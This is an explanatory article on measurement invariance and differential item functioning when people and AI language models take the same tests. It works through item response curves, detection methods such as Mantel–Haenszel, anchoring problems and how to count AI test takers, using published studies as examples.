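# Measurement invariance and differential item functioning between humans and AI models

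## What does it mean for a test item to work the same way for people and for AI models?

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, in the same way, in every group that takes it. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of that invariance in a single question, or item. Psychologists and statisticians developed both ideas to check whether exams, intelligence tests and questionnaires work the same way for different groups of people. The ideas now also apply to comparisons between people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers publish their models' results on university entrance and professional exams next to those of human candidates, and researchers give the models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. How much we can learn from these comparisons depends largely on whether the items work the same way for both.

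A high-school chemistry test shows the difficulty. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared 931 students with six chatbots (two versions each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) on 22 multiple-choice items. Each chatbot took the test 20 times. Item 6 is one of two that require reading partial pictures of particles, such as diagrams of a solution that leave out the solvent molecules. The students got it right 91.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the chatbots. Yet the chatbots did better on the test as a whole, averaging 16.8 correct items to the students' 15.7 when the published pass rates are added up.

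What does a total of 17 then mean? A student who scores 17 can almost certainly answer item 6, because nearly all students can. A chatbot with the same 17 points may well fail it. On item 20 the positions reverse, with every chatbot run correct against 55.2% of students. So the same total can stand for rather different sets of skills, and it is unclear what the chatbots have one point more of. (The chatbot average also mixes older and newer versions, which scored very differently, so no single chatbot need look like it.)

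### Ability and the item response curve

Test theory starts from something nobody observes. A latent trait, or ability, written θ (theta), is whatever the authors of a test want to measure: knowledge of chemistry, say, or extraversion. What they observe is a string of answers. Item response theory connects the two by giving each item a curve, which shows the probability of a right answer at each level of θ. A common form, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, credit to the statistician Birnbaum, is

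P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a test taker of ability θ answers correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Analysts usually set θ = 0 at the average of some population and use its standard deviation as the unit, so θ = 1 is one standard deviation above average. Some versions add a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses, around 25% when there are four options, but the examples here leave it out.

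Suppose an item has a = 1, with difficulty b = −1 for people and b = +1 for models, and that a person and a model both have ability θ = 0. For the person, θ − b = 1, so the probability of passing the item is P = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. For the model, θ − b = −1, so P = 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 0.27.

If a 20-item test has ten items of this kind and ten that are the mirror image (b = +1 for people, −1 for models), the person and the model can each expect 10 right answers, and their equal totals reflect their equal ability. If the test instead has 15 of the first kind and 5 of the second, the change in mix alone raises the person's expected score to 12.3 and lowers the model's to 7.7, although their abilities are still equal. Swapping these proportions puts the model ahead by the same margin.

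This example assumes that the test-takers being compared are equally able, which their answers alone cannot establish. The formula contains only the difference θ − b, so if every item were two units harder for models, their answers would look exactly as they would if the items were the same for everyone and the models were two units less able. To put both groups on one scale, an analyst has to assume that at least some items, the anchor items, work the same way in both. That is often a mild assumption for two groups of schoolchildren, but it is much less obvious for people and language models.

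### Invariance, and its failure in one item

The general definition does not need any particular curve. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took it from work by Mellenbergh of 1989 and showed that it covers an earlier definition of an unbiased test by Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory. Write X for the response, θ for the trait and G for the group. Responses are measurement invariant with respect to group if

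F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ) for every x, θ and g,

where F is the probability of a response no higher than x, given what stands to the right of the bar. Someone who already knows a test taker's θ would predict the answer no better for learning whether the test taker is a person or a model. For an item with only right and wrong answers, the condition is that P(right | θ, person) = P(right | θ, model) at every level of θ. Both groups share one curve, with the same a and the same b. An item has DIF if the equality fails at any level of θ.

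Lord, Mellenbergh and Meredith wrote about human test takers, for a field concerned with admissions and hiring, as did most contributors to Holland and Wainer's standard volume *Differential Item Functioning* (1993). The field calls the baseline group the reference group and the group compared with it the focal group. Zeinfeld and colleagues keep these terms, with people as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. Meredith's definition, however, begins with a parent population for which the test is an appropriate measure, and then selects groups from it by sex, age or the like. People and language models are not obviously parts of any such population. The equation still applies to any two groups that produce answers, but using it assumes that θ means something in both.

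Meredith also cautions that invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance once the analyst also splits them by age. Similarly, an item could work the same way for people and for a pool of models taken together, but differently for a particular model in the pool.

### A gap in pass rates is not yet DIF

Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 0 for everyone, the typical person has θ = 0, and the typical model has θ = 1. The person passes 50% of the time and the model 73%. This gap of 23 percentage points involves no DIF, because a person with θ = 1 would also pass 73% of the time. Psychometricians use the term "impact" for this kind of gap, which reflects a real difference in ability. DIF can also occur without a gap in pass rates. If people with θ = 0 and models with θ = 2 take the earlier item, with b = −1 for people and b = +1 for models, both groups pass 73% of the time even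 though the item is two units harder for models.

For this reason, we can learn little from a single striking item. In one that circulated online, the test-taker must choose whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive, while 33 of the 53 models never did in ten attempts. The gap is large, but without total scores we can't match the models that fail with people of equal ability. The item's difficulty also doesn't seem to be fixed for models as a group. Opper, the company behind this informal test, later gave six models a reworded version, and all six answered correctly.

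The chemistry item is a better candidate for DIF because, for this item, the groups can be compared at equal scores on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues used a regression that held the score on the other 21 items constant and found that chatbots did worse than students on item 6. With a second method, they classified the item as favoring chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the chatbots' higher total score and much lower pass rate on the item.

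When equally able test takers from different groups perform differently on an item, the usual explanation is that the item also draws on a second ability, which the groups possess unequally. A mathematics question in difficult English is harder for second-language students than for native speakers who know just as much mathematics. Something similar may hold for riddles like the car wash. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that models which went along with an impossible task could often supply the relevant everyday fact once the researchers removed the framing of the task. Such items may therefore measure resistance to distraction at least as much as common sense.

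Borsboom and colleagues describe a case that does not fit this explanation. A hypothetical questionnaire measures people's height without a ruler and includes the statement "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman is more likely to agree than a man of the same height, because she pictures a team of women and he pictures a team of men. The item has DIF by the definition above, although it measures only height, relative to one's own group. Personality questionnaires may contain many items like this, and it is unclear what comparison group, if any, shapes a language model's answers to them.

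### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Mellenbergh (1982), in *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias*, distinguished two forms that DIF can take. In uniform DIF one group has the same advantage at every level of ability. The item with a = 1 and difficulties of −1 and +1 is an example, so long as one measures the advantage in odds (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). In non-uniform DIF the size of the advantage, or even its direction, changes with ability. Let an item have b = 0 in both groups, with a = 2 for people and a = 0.5 for models:

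| Ability θ | Uniform: people | Uniform: models | Non-uniform: people | Non-uniform: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 2% | 27% |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 98% | 73% |

In the uniform case, a person's odds of passing are about 7.4 times those of an equally able model in every row, though the gap in percentage points varies. In the non-uniform case, models do better than equally able people at low ability and worse at high ability. If both groups' abilities are spread evenly around zero, each group passes half the time overall, so comparing their pass rates would show no difference.

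### The same idea for graded answers: three levels of invariance

Many questionnaires ask for a rating from 1 to 5. Here analysts generally replace the curve with a straight line:

response = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the average response at θ = 0. The loading is how many points the response rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. The loading corresponds to discrimination, and a high intercept corresponds to an easy item. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) compares the two approaches on mood ratings from Minnesota and China. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), which opposes giving human tests to AI, applies the straight-line version and Meredith's definition to people and language models.

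Factor analysis, the method behind the equation, infers latent traits (called factors) from how responses to different items rise and fall together. Invariance has several levels, and each level permits more kinds of comparison between groups than the one before.

| Level | What the groups share | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which items belong to which | Whether the same broad traits appear in both groups; no scores |
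| Metric | The above, plus equal loadings | Differences within one group with differences within the other, and how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The above, plus equal intercepts | The average level of the trait in the two groups |

Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an intercept of 3.0 for people and 3.5 for models. The item then meets metric invariance but not scalar invariance. Two models one unit apart on the trait will differ by 0.8 points on average, as two people would. But if both groups average θ = 0, the models will still score half a point higher, and a reader who took the scores at face value would place them about 0.6 units higher on the trait, even though the groups do not differ on it. If the loading for models were only 0.2, score differences between models could not be compared with those between people either.

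A model's scores can look human even when the configural level fails. Personality questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am quiet" on a scale for extraversion, which are scored in reverse. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits, so this model would look like a fairly typical person even though no trait produced its answers.

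A stricter level also requires the errors to vary equally in both groups. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions needs this, since otherwise two equally qualified applicants from different groups can have different chances of being selected. Wu, Li and Zumbo, who write mainly about comparisons between countries, also treat it as necessary and warn against assuming comparability without evidence. Groups of people often fail to meet this standard.

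### Norms, percentiles and IQs

A raw score of 39 out of 50 is hard to interpret by itself. Test publishers therefore give the test to a large sample from a defined population, usually in age bands, and record the distribution of scores, which is called the norm. A percentile is the share of the norm sample that scored below a given raw score. To get an IQ, the publisher in effect subtracts the average of the test taker's age group from the raw score, divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplies by 15 and adds 100. If the average is 30 and the standard deviation is 6, a score of 39 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives an IQ of about 123 and, if the scores follow a bell curve, the 93rd percentile.

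Both numbers describe a position among particular people. Sühr and colleagues stress that a test is closely tied to the population used to calibrate it. They give English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89 as an example of a target population, and note that nobody would give the SAT, an American university entrance exam for older adolescents, to young children.

The conversion also depends only on the total score, not on which items produced it. In the 20-item test with 15 items that favour people, suppose the norm sample averages 12.3 with a standard deviation of 4. The model, whose expected score is 7.7, would get an IQ of about 83, although its ability is exactly average. If the proportions were swapped and people averaged 7.7 with the same standard deviation, the model would get about 117.

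## How is differential item functioning detected, and what can the tests not tell?

To check whether a test favours people or models, an analyst compares how people and models who seem equally able answer each item. Every method needs a proxy for ability, and nearly all derive it from answers to the same test. This can work well for finding items that stand out from the rest, but it cannot show whether the test as a whole is harder for models or the models are less able.

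### Mantel–Haenszel: comparing test takers with similar scores

Mantel and Haenszel published the simplest method in 1959, for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discussed its use for test items. The analyst sorts all test takers into bands by total score, counts each group's right and wrong answers to the item within each band, and combines the bands into one odds ratio.

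Suppose 200 people and 20 models have answered an item. Half of each group scored low on the test as a whole, and half scored high:

| Score band | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Among low scorers, the odds of a right answer are 60 to 40 for people and 4 to 6 for models, which gives an odds ratio of (60 × 6)/(40 × 4) = 2.25. Among high scorers it is (90 × 3)/(10 × 7) = 3.86. To get the common odds ratio, α, the analyst divides each of these products by the number of test takers in its band (110 in both) and adds up the top and bottom separately:

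α = (360/110 + 270/110) / (160/110 + 70/110) = 630/230 = 2.74

At a similar total score, then, a person's odds of getting the item right are nearly three times a model's.

The direction of the odds ratio α depends on convention, and it is easy to read a whole table of results backwards by assuming the wrong one. With people as the reference group and their odds in the numerator, a ratio above 1 means the item favours people, a ratio below 1 means it favours models, and 1 means no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, instead reports −2.35 times the natural logarithm of α. On this scale, a negative value means the item works against the focal group, here the models. The item above gets −2.37.

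The customary size classes also come from ETS. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives them in logits, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. Class A is negligible. Class B (slight to moderate) starts at 0.43 logits, an odds ratio of about 1.5, and class C (moderate to large) starts at 0.64 logits, an odds ratio of about 1.9. The item in the example, at 1.01 logits, is well into class C.

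However, the classes also require statistical significance. An item in class B must differ reliably from zero, and one in class C must reliably exceed 0.43 logits. With only 20 models, the standard error in the example is about 0.52 logits, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1 to 7.6. Under the full ETS rule the item would stay in class A. With ten times as many test takers and the same proportions, it would move to class C. (Even this treats the 20 models as independent of one another, which is doubtful if some are repeated runs of the same system.)

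The method combines all bands into one number, so it suits uniform DIF but can miss non-uniform DIF completely. The earlier item with a = 2 for people and a = 0.5 for models is an example. At θ = −1, the models' odds of passing are about 4.5 times the people's, and at θ = +1 the reverse is true. With equal numbers of people and models at both levels, the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

### Logistic regression: letting the gap change with ability

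Logistic regression can pick up an item like that. The analyst fits the equation

log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

where S is the matching score and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. In practice this means fitting three versions, first with the score alone, then with the group term, then with the product of score and group. If the group term improves the fit, there is evidence of uniform DIF. If the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

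If S measured ability perfectly, the item with unequal discriminations would have β₁ = 2, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −1.5. An item with a = 1 for everyone and difficulties of −1 for people and +1 for models would have β₂ = −2 and β₃ = 0. A negative β₂ means models do worse, so its sign is again opposite to that of log α.

In a large sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Analysts therefore also check how much adding the two group terms raises R², a measure of how well the equation accounts for the answers. Jodoin and Gierl (2001) proposed treating a rise below 0.035 as negligible and one of 0.07 or more as large. Zeinfeld and colleagues used the 0.035 cut-off in their comparison of students and chatbots. Logistic regression has several versions of R², which give different values on the same data, so a cut-off that suits one may not suit another.

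The equation also assumes that the log odds follow a straight line in each group. If models do worse than people at middling scores but equally well at low and high scores, the two lines may fit about equally well and the test can miss the item.

### Comparing item response models

Both methods so far match test takers on an observed score. With item response theory, the analyst instead estimates ability and the item curves together. The analyst first fits a model in which every item has the same discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) for both groups, while the average and spread of ability may differ between groups. The analyst then fits a second model in which the item under study has its own a and b for the AI models. If twice the gain in log-likelihood (a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted model) exceeds 5.99, the difference is significant at the 5% level. A difference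 in b alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in a is non-uniform DIF. When all discriminations equal 1, the gap in difficulty equals the log odds ratio, so the ETS boundaries of 0.43 and 0.64 apply directly.

Bechger and Maris (2015) describe a weakness of this procedure in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*. The first fit assumes that no item has DIF, while the second assumes that only the item under study has it. If two items have DIF, both assumptions are false. The comparison still tends to favor the second fit because it has fewer restrictions, which helps explain why analysts flag too many items. The conclusion also depends on the curve fitting well in each group separately, because a badly fitting curve can look like DIF.

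### Multi-group factor analysis

For questionnaires with graded answers, analysts usually start with a linear model at the configural level, add the metric and then the scalar restrictions, and check whether each addition makes the fit much worse. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which shows how much better the model fits than one that treats the items as unrelated, with 1 as a perfect fit. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) proposed a rule of thumb that a drop in CFI of more than 0.01 is evidence against invariance.

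This procedure matches on the estimated factor. Unequal intercepts correspond to uniform DIF and unequal loadings to non-uniform DIF. The CFI measures the fit of the whole questionnaire, so one item with DIF among fifty may barely change it. If the scalar stage fails, the analyst can free the intercepts of the worst items and keep the others equal, which is called partial invariance. The comparison of group averages then depends on whether the items kept equal are in fact invariant.

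Factor analysis also needs answers that vary, and language models' answers do not always vary enough. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to a personality questionnaire varied too little for factor analysis when the models were given neither a persona to imitate nor a preset first answer. This was true even at settings that make output more random.

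### When the matching score is itself distorted

All these methods compare people and models who are equally able according to other items. If those items have DIF, the comparison goes wrong.

Consider again the 20-item test with 15 items that are two units harder for models and five that are two units easier, on which a model of average ability (θ = 0) scores 7.7 on average. People who score 7.7 on average have an ability of about −1.1, so matching on the total pairs this model with weaker people. Now add an item with b = 0 for everyone. The model passes it 50% of the time and the people matched with it 25%. An item with no DIF at all therefore appears to favour models by odds of three to one, which is well into ETS's class C. Meanwhile the 15 items appear to favour people by only about 2.5 to one, when the true figure is 7.4, and the five appear to favour models by about 22 to one. (These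 figures match on expected scores. Actual scores contain luck as well, so the results would differ somewhat.)

Analysts often leave the item under study out of the matching score, but Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that this does not correct for DIF in the remaining items.

The usual remedy is purification. The analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, retests with the shorter score, and repeats until the set of flagged items stops changing. This can help when only a few items have DIF, but it would make matters worse on the 20-item test. The five items that favour models look the most extreme, so an analyst who starts with the most extreme items removes those five. The remaining 15 are all harder for models by the same two units, so none of them shows DIF any longer and the procedure stops. The resulting estimate of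 the model's ability is −2, although the true value is 0.

The procedure has reached a stable answer here, but as Wallin and Huang note, that alone does not make the remaining items invariant. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) also warns that stepwise selection is sensitive to the initial set of anchor items and to whether the analyst adds or removes items. Bechger and Maris go further and hold that purification yields no valid test once more than one item has DIF.

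Total scores can also match test takers poorly when no item is flawed. ETS gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few on geometry. Matching on the total score mostly matches people on algebra, so if two groups differ in geometry, the geometry questions may show DIF even though they are fair. ETS therefore does not treat DIF as proof of bias. The same caution applies to comparisons between people and models, because their skill profiles may differ much more than those of two groups of pupils.

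### Groups whose abilities barely overlap

Matching requires people and models with similar scores. If all 20 models in the Mantel–Haenszel example had scored high, the 100 low-scoring people would have added nothing to the result, because a band without models contributes zero to both sums. If every model scored above every person, there would be no odds ratio to compute. Logistic regression would still give a result, but only by extending each group's line into a range where that group has no data. Zeinfeld and colleagues avoided this by removing students who scored in ranges where no chatbot did, so their results describe only the remaining students.

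Small samples worsen the problem because they force the analyst to use broad score bands. Suppose one band contains people with θ = 0 and models with θ = 1. On an item without DIF, the people pass 50% of the time and the models 73%. The difference in ability alone produces an odds ratio of 0.37 for people relative to models, which looks like large DIF in the models' favor.

It is not clear how much such mismatches matter in practice. Bechger and Maris list simulation studies in which the results of Mantel–Haenszel, logistic regression and other methods changed with the gap in ability between the groups. But *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* reports that the Mantel–Haenszel ratio was much the same whether one matched on observed scores or on true ability, even when the groups had fairly different ability distributions. That is reassuring for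 large samples, which studies of AI models seldom have. A model that gets every item right also provides no information about which items are harder for it.

### Only relative difficulty shows in the answers

Even with plenty of test takers, good overlap and curves that fit, we cannot tell from the answers alone how difficult an item is for models compared with people.

The item curve depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, θ − b. In the Rasch model, where a = 1 for every item, adding the same constant to every AI model's ability and to every item's difficulty for AI models therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Testing more models on more items of the same kind does not determine this constant.

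Adding the same constant to every item's difficulty does not change the distances between items, so an item that is one unit harder than another for models stays one unit harder. Bechger and Maris argue from this that the answers determine only the relative difficulties of items. They conclude that DIF cannot be a property of a single item, and that the long search for "DIF items" was misdirected. One can only test whether the distance between two items is the same in both groups.

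In their own test, the analyst estimates the item difficulties separately in each group, calculates the difference in difficulty for every pair of items, and compares these differences across the groups. An overall test checks for any DIF, and further tests identify the pairs whose difference in difficulty is larger or smaller in one group than in another. Items whose differences from one another stay the same across the groups form clusters.

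Bechger and Maris applied this to 15 items from an intelligence test, which 424 twelve-year-olds took on a computer and 572 on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed clearly (p < 0.0001). About 22% of the pairwise comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and the items seemed to fall into three clusters. These were convenience samples, so differences between the two groups of children may have contributed to the result. In Bechger and Maris's simulations, groups of fewer than 500 test takers were too small to detect even moderate changes in the relative difficulty of a pair of items, and it would be hard to assemble that many AI models.

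Bechger and Maris admit that their method may seem of little use to practitioners who want to know which items to remove. It also can't fully separate item effects from overall differences between people and AI models. If the distance between two items' difficulties is the same for both groups, the items may work the same way for people and models, or both may be harder for models by the same amount. When discriminations vary too, the scale's unit is arbitrary as well as its zero point, so the analyst has to compare distances with the distance between two reference items.

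### What an anchor decides

To fix that constant, an analyst usually chooses an anchor item. Suppose that three items, which we can call easy, medium and hard, have difficulties of −1, 0 and +1 for people. A model passes each of them 73% of the time over many attempts. In the Rasch model, a pass rate of 73% means that ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, so the three items must be equally difficult for this model. Its ability depends on the anchor:

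| Anchor item | Model's ability | Easy item, for the model | Medium item, for the model | Hard item, for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | As for people | 1 unit easier | 2 units easier |
| Medium | 1 | 1 unit harder | As for people | 1 unit easier |
| Hard | 2 | 2 units harder | 1 unit harder | As for people |

Every row predicts a pass rate of 73% on every item, so the data cannot show which row is right. But if human ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is at the 50th percentile in the top row, the 84th in the middle row and the 98th in the bottom row. Only the differences in difficulty between items are the same in every row. The hard item is two units harder than the easy one for people, and no harder for the model.

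The same thing happens with two groups of people. In *A Different View on DIF*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) imagine a short arithmetic test for pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. One item is 365 − 277, another is (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and the third involves fractions. The difference in difficulty between the last two items is the same in both groups, but the subtraction's difficulty relative to them changes. An analyst could anchor on the last two, because they form the larger set that agrees, or on the subtraction, because teachers would expect both groups to know it, while only the older pupils have learned which operation comes first. The two analyses fit equally well, but with a fixed pass mark, half of the pupils in one group pass under the first and about 10% under the second.

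Real data show similar instability. Bechger and Maris analysed six items that 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers had taken, comparing those from vocational education with those who came straight from secondary school. Three methods all flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. After the researchers removed items 14 and 16, all three methods cleared items 22 and 24 and flagged item 3, which had looked fine before. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since they can all depend on the same arbitrary choice. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes a 13-item exam that two groups took in back-to-back sessions. With item 1 as the anchor, almost every other item appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups, and the choice of anchor strongly influenced the results.

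### Why the methods assume that most items are free of DIF

The responses alone cannot give a definite answer. The analyst has to add something to them, usually the assumption that few items have DIF.

Wallin and Huang illustrate the anchoring problem with five Rasch items. On one scale, the focal group's advantages are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst wrongly anchors on the last item, they become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8 to compensate. Both versions fit the data equally well. An analyst who believes that DIF is rare will prefer the first, because its absolute differences sum to 1.4 rather than 2.6. In the Rasch model, choosing the smallest sum amounts to setting the median difference to zero. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, propose a related rule that aligns the two sets of difficulties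 using the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics. Other methods estimate all the parameters at once, with a penalty that pushes small differences to exactly zero.

These rules spare the analyst from choosing an anchor by hand, but they still require an assumption. Bechger and Maris describe the idea that DIF items must be a minority as an opinion that no data can confirm or refute. They also report a remark by the psychometrician Norman Verhelst that items that are a minority in one test may be the majority in another.

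In the three-item example, the items imply abilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the model, so the median rule gives an estimate of 1. If the publisher adds two more items with a difficulty of +1 for people, and the model again passes each 73% of the time, the implied abilities are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The median is now 2, so the model's estimated ability rises by one standard deviation even though the model has not changed.

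We have little reason to expect that only a few items will function differently for people and language models. Test developers typically keep items that separate more able people from less able ones, and most never checked whether those items do the same for models. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students with chatbots on 22 chemistry items and flagged 17 using Mantel–Haenszel, which they found noisy, but only 10 using logistic regression.

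The median rule can work even if most items have DIF, as long as the items that favour people and those that favour models balance out around zero. But that balance depends on which items the test contains, and there is no particular reason to expect it. An analyst could instead justify an anchor by its content, as with the subtraction for schoolchildren. That requires a reason to think the anchor item makes the same demands on a person and a model, and it is hard to say which item would.

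A change that affects every item equally is even harder to deal with, because it doesn't alter the differences in difficulty between items. If a model had seen an exam during training and every item became one unit easier for it as a result, none of these tests would show DIF, and the model's estimated ability would be one unit higher.

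## What counts as a sample of AI test takers, and do different models form one group?

Methods for detecting DIF treat each row of a data file as an independent test taker. This is seldom a problem with people, because each pupil hands in one answer sheet. With AI models, it is less clear what a row should represent. Researchers have used rows for different models, repeated runs of the same model, and one model imitating many people. These files look alike but support claims about different populations, and they often contain far fewer independent test takers than rows.

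### Models, runs and personas

A set of different models comes closest to a sample of people. The models differ in ability, so the data can show how the chance of success on an item rises with ability. The set could in principle represent a wider population, such as all openly released models of a certain size. Researchers still have to decide what counts as one test taker. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, notes that on knowledge tests this is usually a single language model. On tasks such as fixing software bugs, it is a model and its scaffold, the program around the model that handles search, tools and recovery from errors. Part of the measured ability then comes from the scaffold.

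The scoring method matters too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined two public sets of results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The 22 models that appear in both sets tended to have higher estimated abilities in one than in the other. Much of the gap seems to come from scoring, since one set records whether the model's answer was right and the other records the probability it gave to the right option.

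Repeated runs of one model represent only the answers that model would give to this prompt at these settings. They are suitable for estimating how often that model gets an item right. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated queries may reduce noise without adding independent respondents. All the runs also share one ability, so they cannot show how success on an item changes with ability. If one run scores 18 and another 15, an analyst who matches each run with people who have the same total is mostly matching on chance differences between runs.

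When researchers tell a model to answer as different personas, such as a 60-year-old woman or a male student, the answer sheets differ mainly because the instructions do. At best, the answers represent the people described in the instructions, not the model itself or other models. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper, had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude) fill in the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, as people from different demographic groups. The simulated answers showed DIF between genders, but its pattern differed from the one in human data.

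Studies that assign personas to models test how well the models simulate people. A depression score from such a study describes the character being played, and when a model plays a weak pupil on a mathematics test, a wrong answer may be a successful imitation. Factor analysis needs variation, which a model's own answers may lack. Personas supply variation, but only between the characters the model plays.

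### How much information repeated runs contain

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of each household. Suppose a sample consists of equal clusters of m responses, and two responses from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of an average is then larger than it would be with independent responses, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

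design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by this factor. With 20 runs of each of six models, as in the chemistry study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, and an assumed ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2. The 120 responses then carry about as much information as 120/16.2 = 7.4 independent ones. For an item that the models pass half the time, the 95% confidence interval for their pass rate is about ±36 percentage points, compared with about ±9 for 120 independent responses.

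The value of 0.8 is illustrative, not estimated from the chemistry data, but it is plausible. ρ is about 0.8 if three of the six models pass an item 95% of the time and the other three pass it 5% of the time. Where answers vary more from run to run, ρ is lower, and at 0.1 the same 120 responses would count as about 41 independent ones. Matching on the total score also removes some of the differences between models, so the ρ that matters for a DIF test can be lower than the one for raw pass rates.

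Adding runs of the same models barely increases the effective sample size. With six models and ρ = 0.8, even a thousand runs of each would be equivalent to only 7.5 independent responses. This design effect matters for claims about AI models in general, but not for claims about those six chatbots alone, because the runs are a good sample of their answers.

Different models are not fully independent either, because many share training data or descend from the same original model. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the MMLU answers of 1,000 open-model entries on a public leaderboard. These entries covered 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of model family and size, an average of 20 entries per combination. If entries within a combination had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 entries would provide about as much information as 150 independent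 ones.

Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy harmless for estimates of item difficulty. When they split the pool into two random halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.992. But closely related models can be in both halves, so the correlation mainly shows that another sample from the same leaderboard would give much the same estimates. It is weak evidence about models from other sources.

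### Is there a population to sample from?

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the idea of a population of language models may itself be flawed, for three reasons. Commercial developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, so weaker ones never enter the data. The population also changes quickly, whereas human IQ scores drift slowly. Finally, language models have design parameters, such as size, that strongly influence their scores on most tasks and have no equivalent in people. An analyst can therefore mistake size for an ability, and Kearns reports signs of this in factor analyses of 4,395 models. In a DIF study, matching on total score may in effect pair people of a certain ability with models of a certain size.

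These objections do not rule out statistics on models. Samples of people are often convenience samples too, and Kearns still fits factor models after including size as a variable. Someone who tests every leading model available in a given month has no sampling problem, though the results describe only that month. But all three objections apply to a claim that an item is hard "for AI", because it is unclear which models the claim covers and whether it includes future ones.

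The selection also narrows the range of ability, because weak models go unpublished. The strong models that remain get nearly everything right. For example, a model with θ = 4 would pass an easy item (b = −1) 99.3% of the time. If the item were two units harder for models than for people, the model would still pass it 95.3% of the time. Over 20 runs, the expected number of errors would rise only from 0.1 to 0.9, so even large DIF would be very hard to detect. Harder items avoid this ceiling, but few people may pass them.

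There are also few models to work with. The answer data that Stanford AIMS Lab describes cover 134 combinations of model and scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They cover 19 models for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and 14 systems for the web-navigation test WebArena. All are far below the 500 or so per group that Bechger and Maris's pairwise test needed.

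### Are the same items difficult for every model family?

Paquin and Jain also ran the Mantel–Haenszel test between families of models. They compared the 319 models of Meta's Llama family with three other families and matched them by ability in ten bands. The share of MMLU items in ETS's class B or C was 42.9% for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Only 4,714 of the 14,042 items, about a third, were in class A in all three comparisons. The share in class B or C was about seven percentage points higher for science and mathematics items than for the rest.

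These shares are large for groups made up entirely of language models. A broad difference in scientific ability probably does not explain most of them, since Paquin and Jain estimate that ability in science and mathematics correlates at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. But dependence between models may have inflated the shares. If most Solar entries descend from one base model, for example, the test compares the Llama family with the response patterns of that one model. Paquin and Jain treat the result as supplementary and do not claim to have proved that the abilities of different models cannot be compared.

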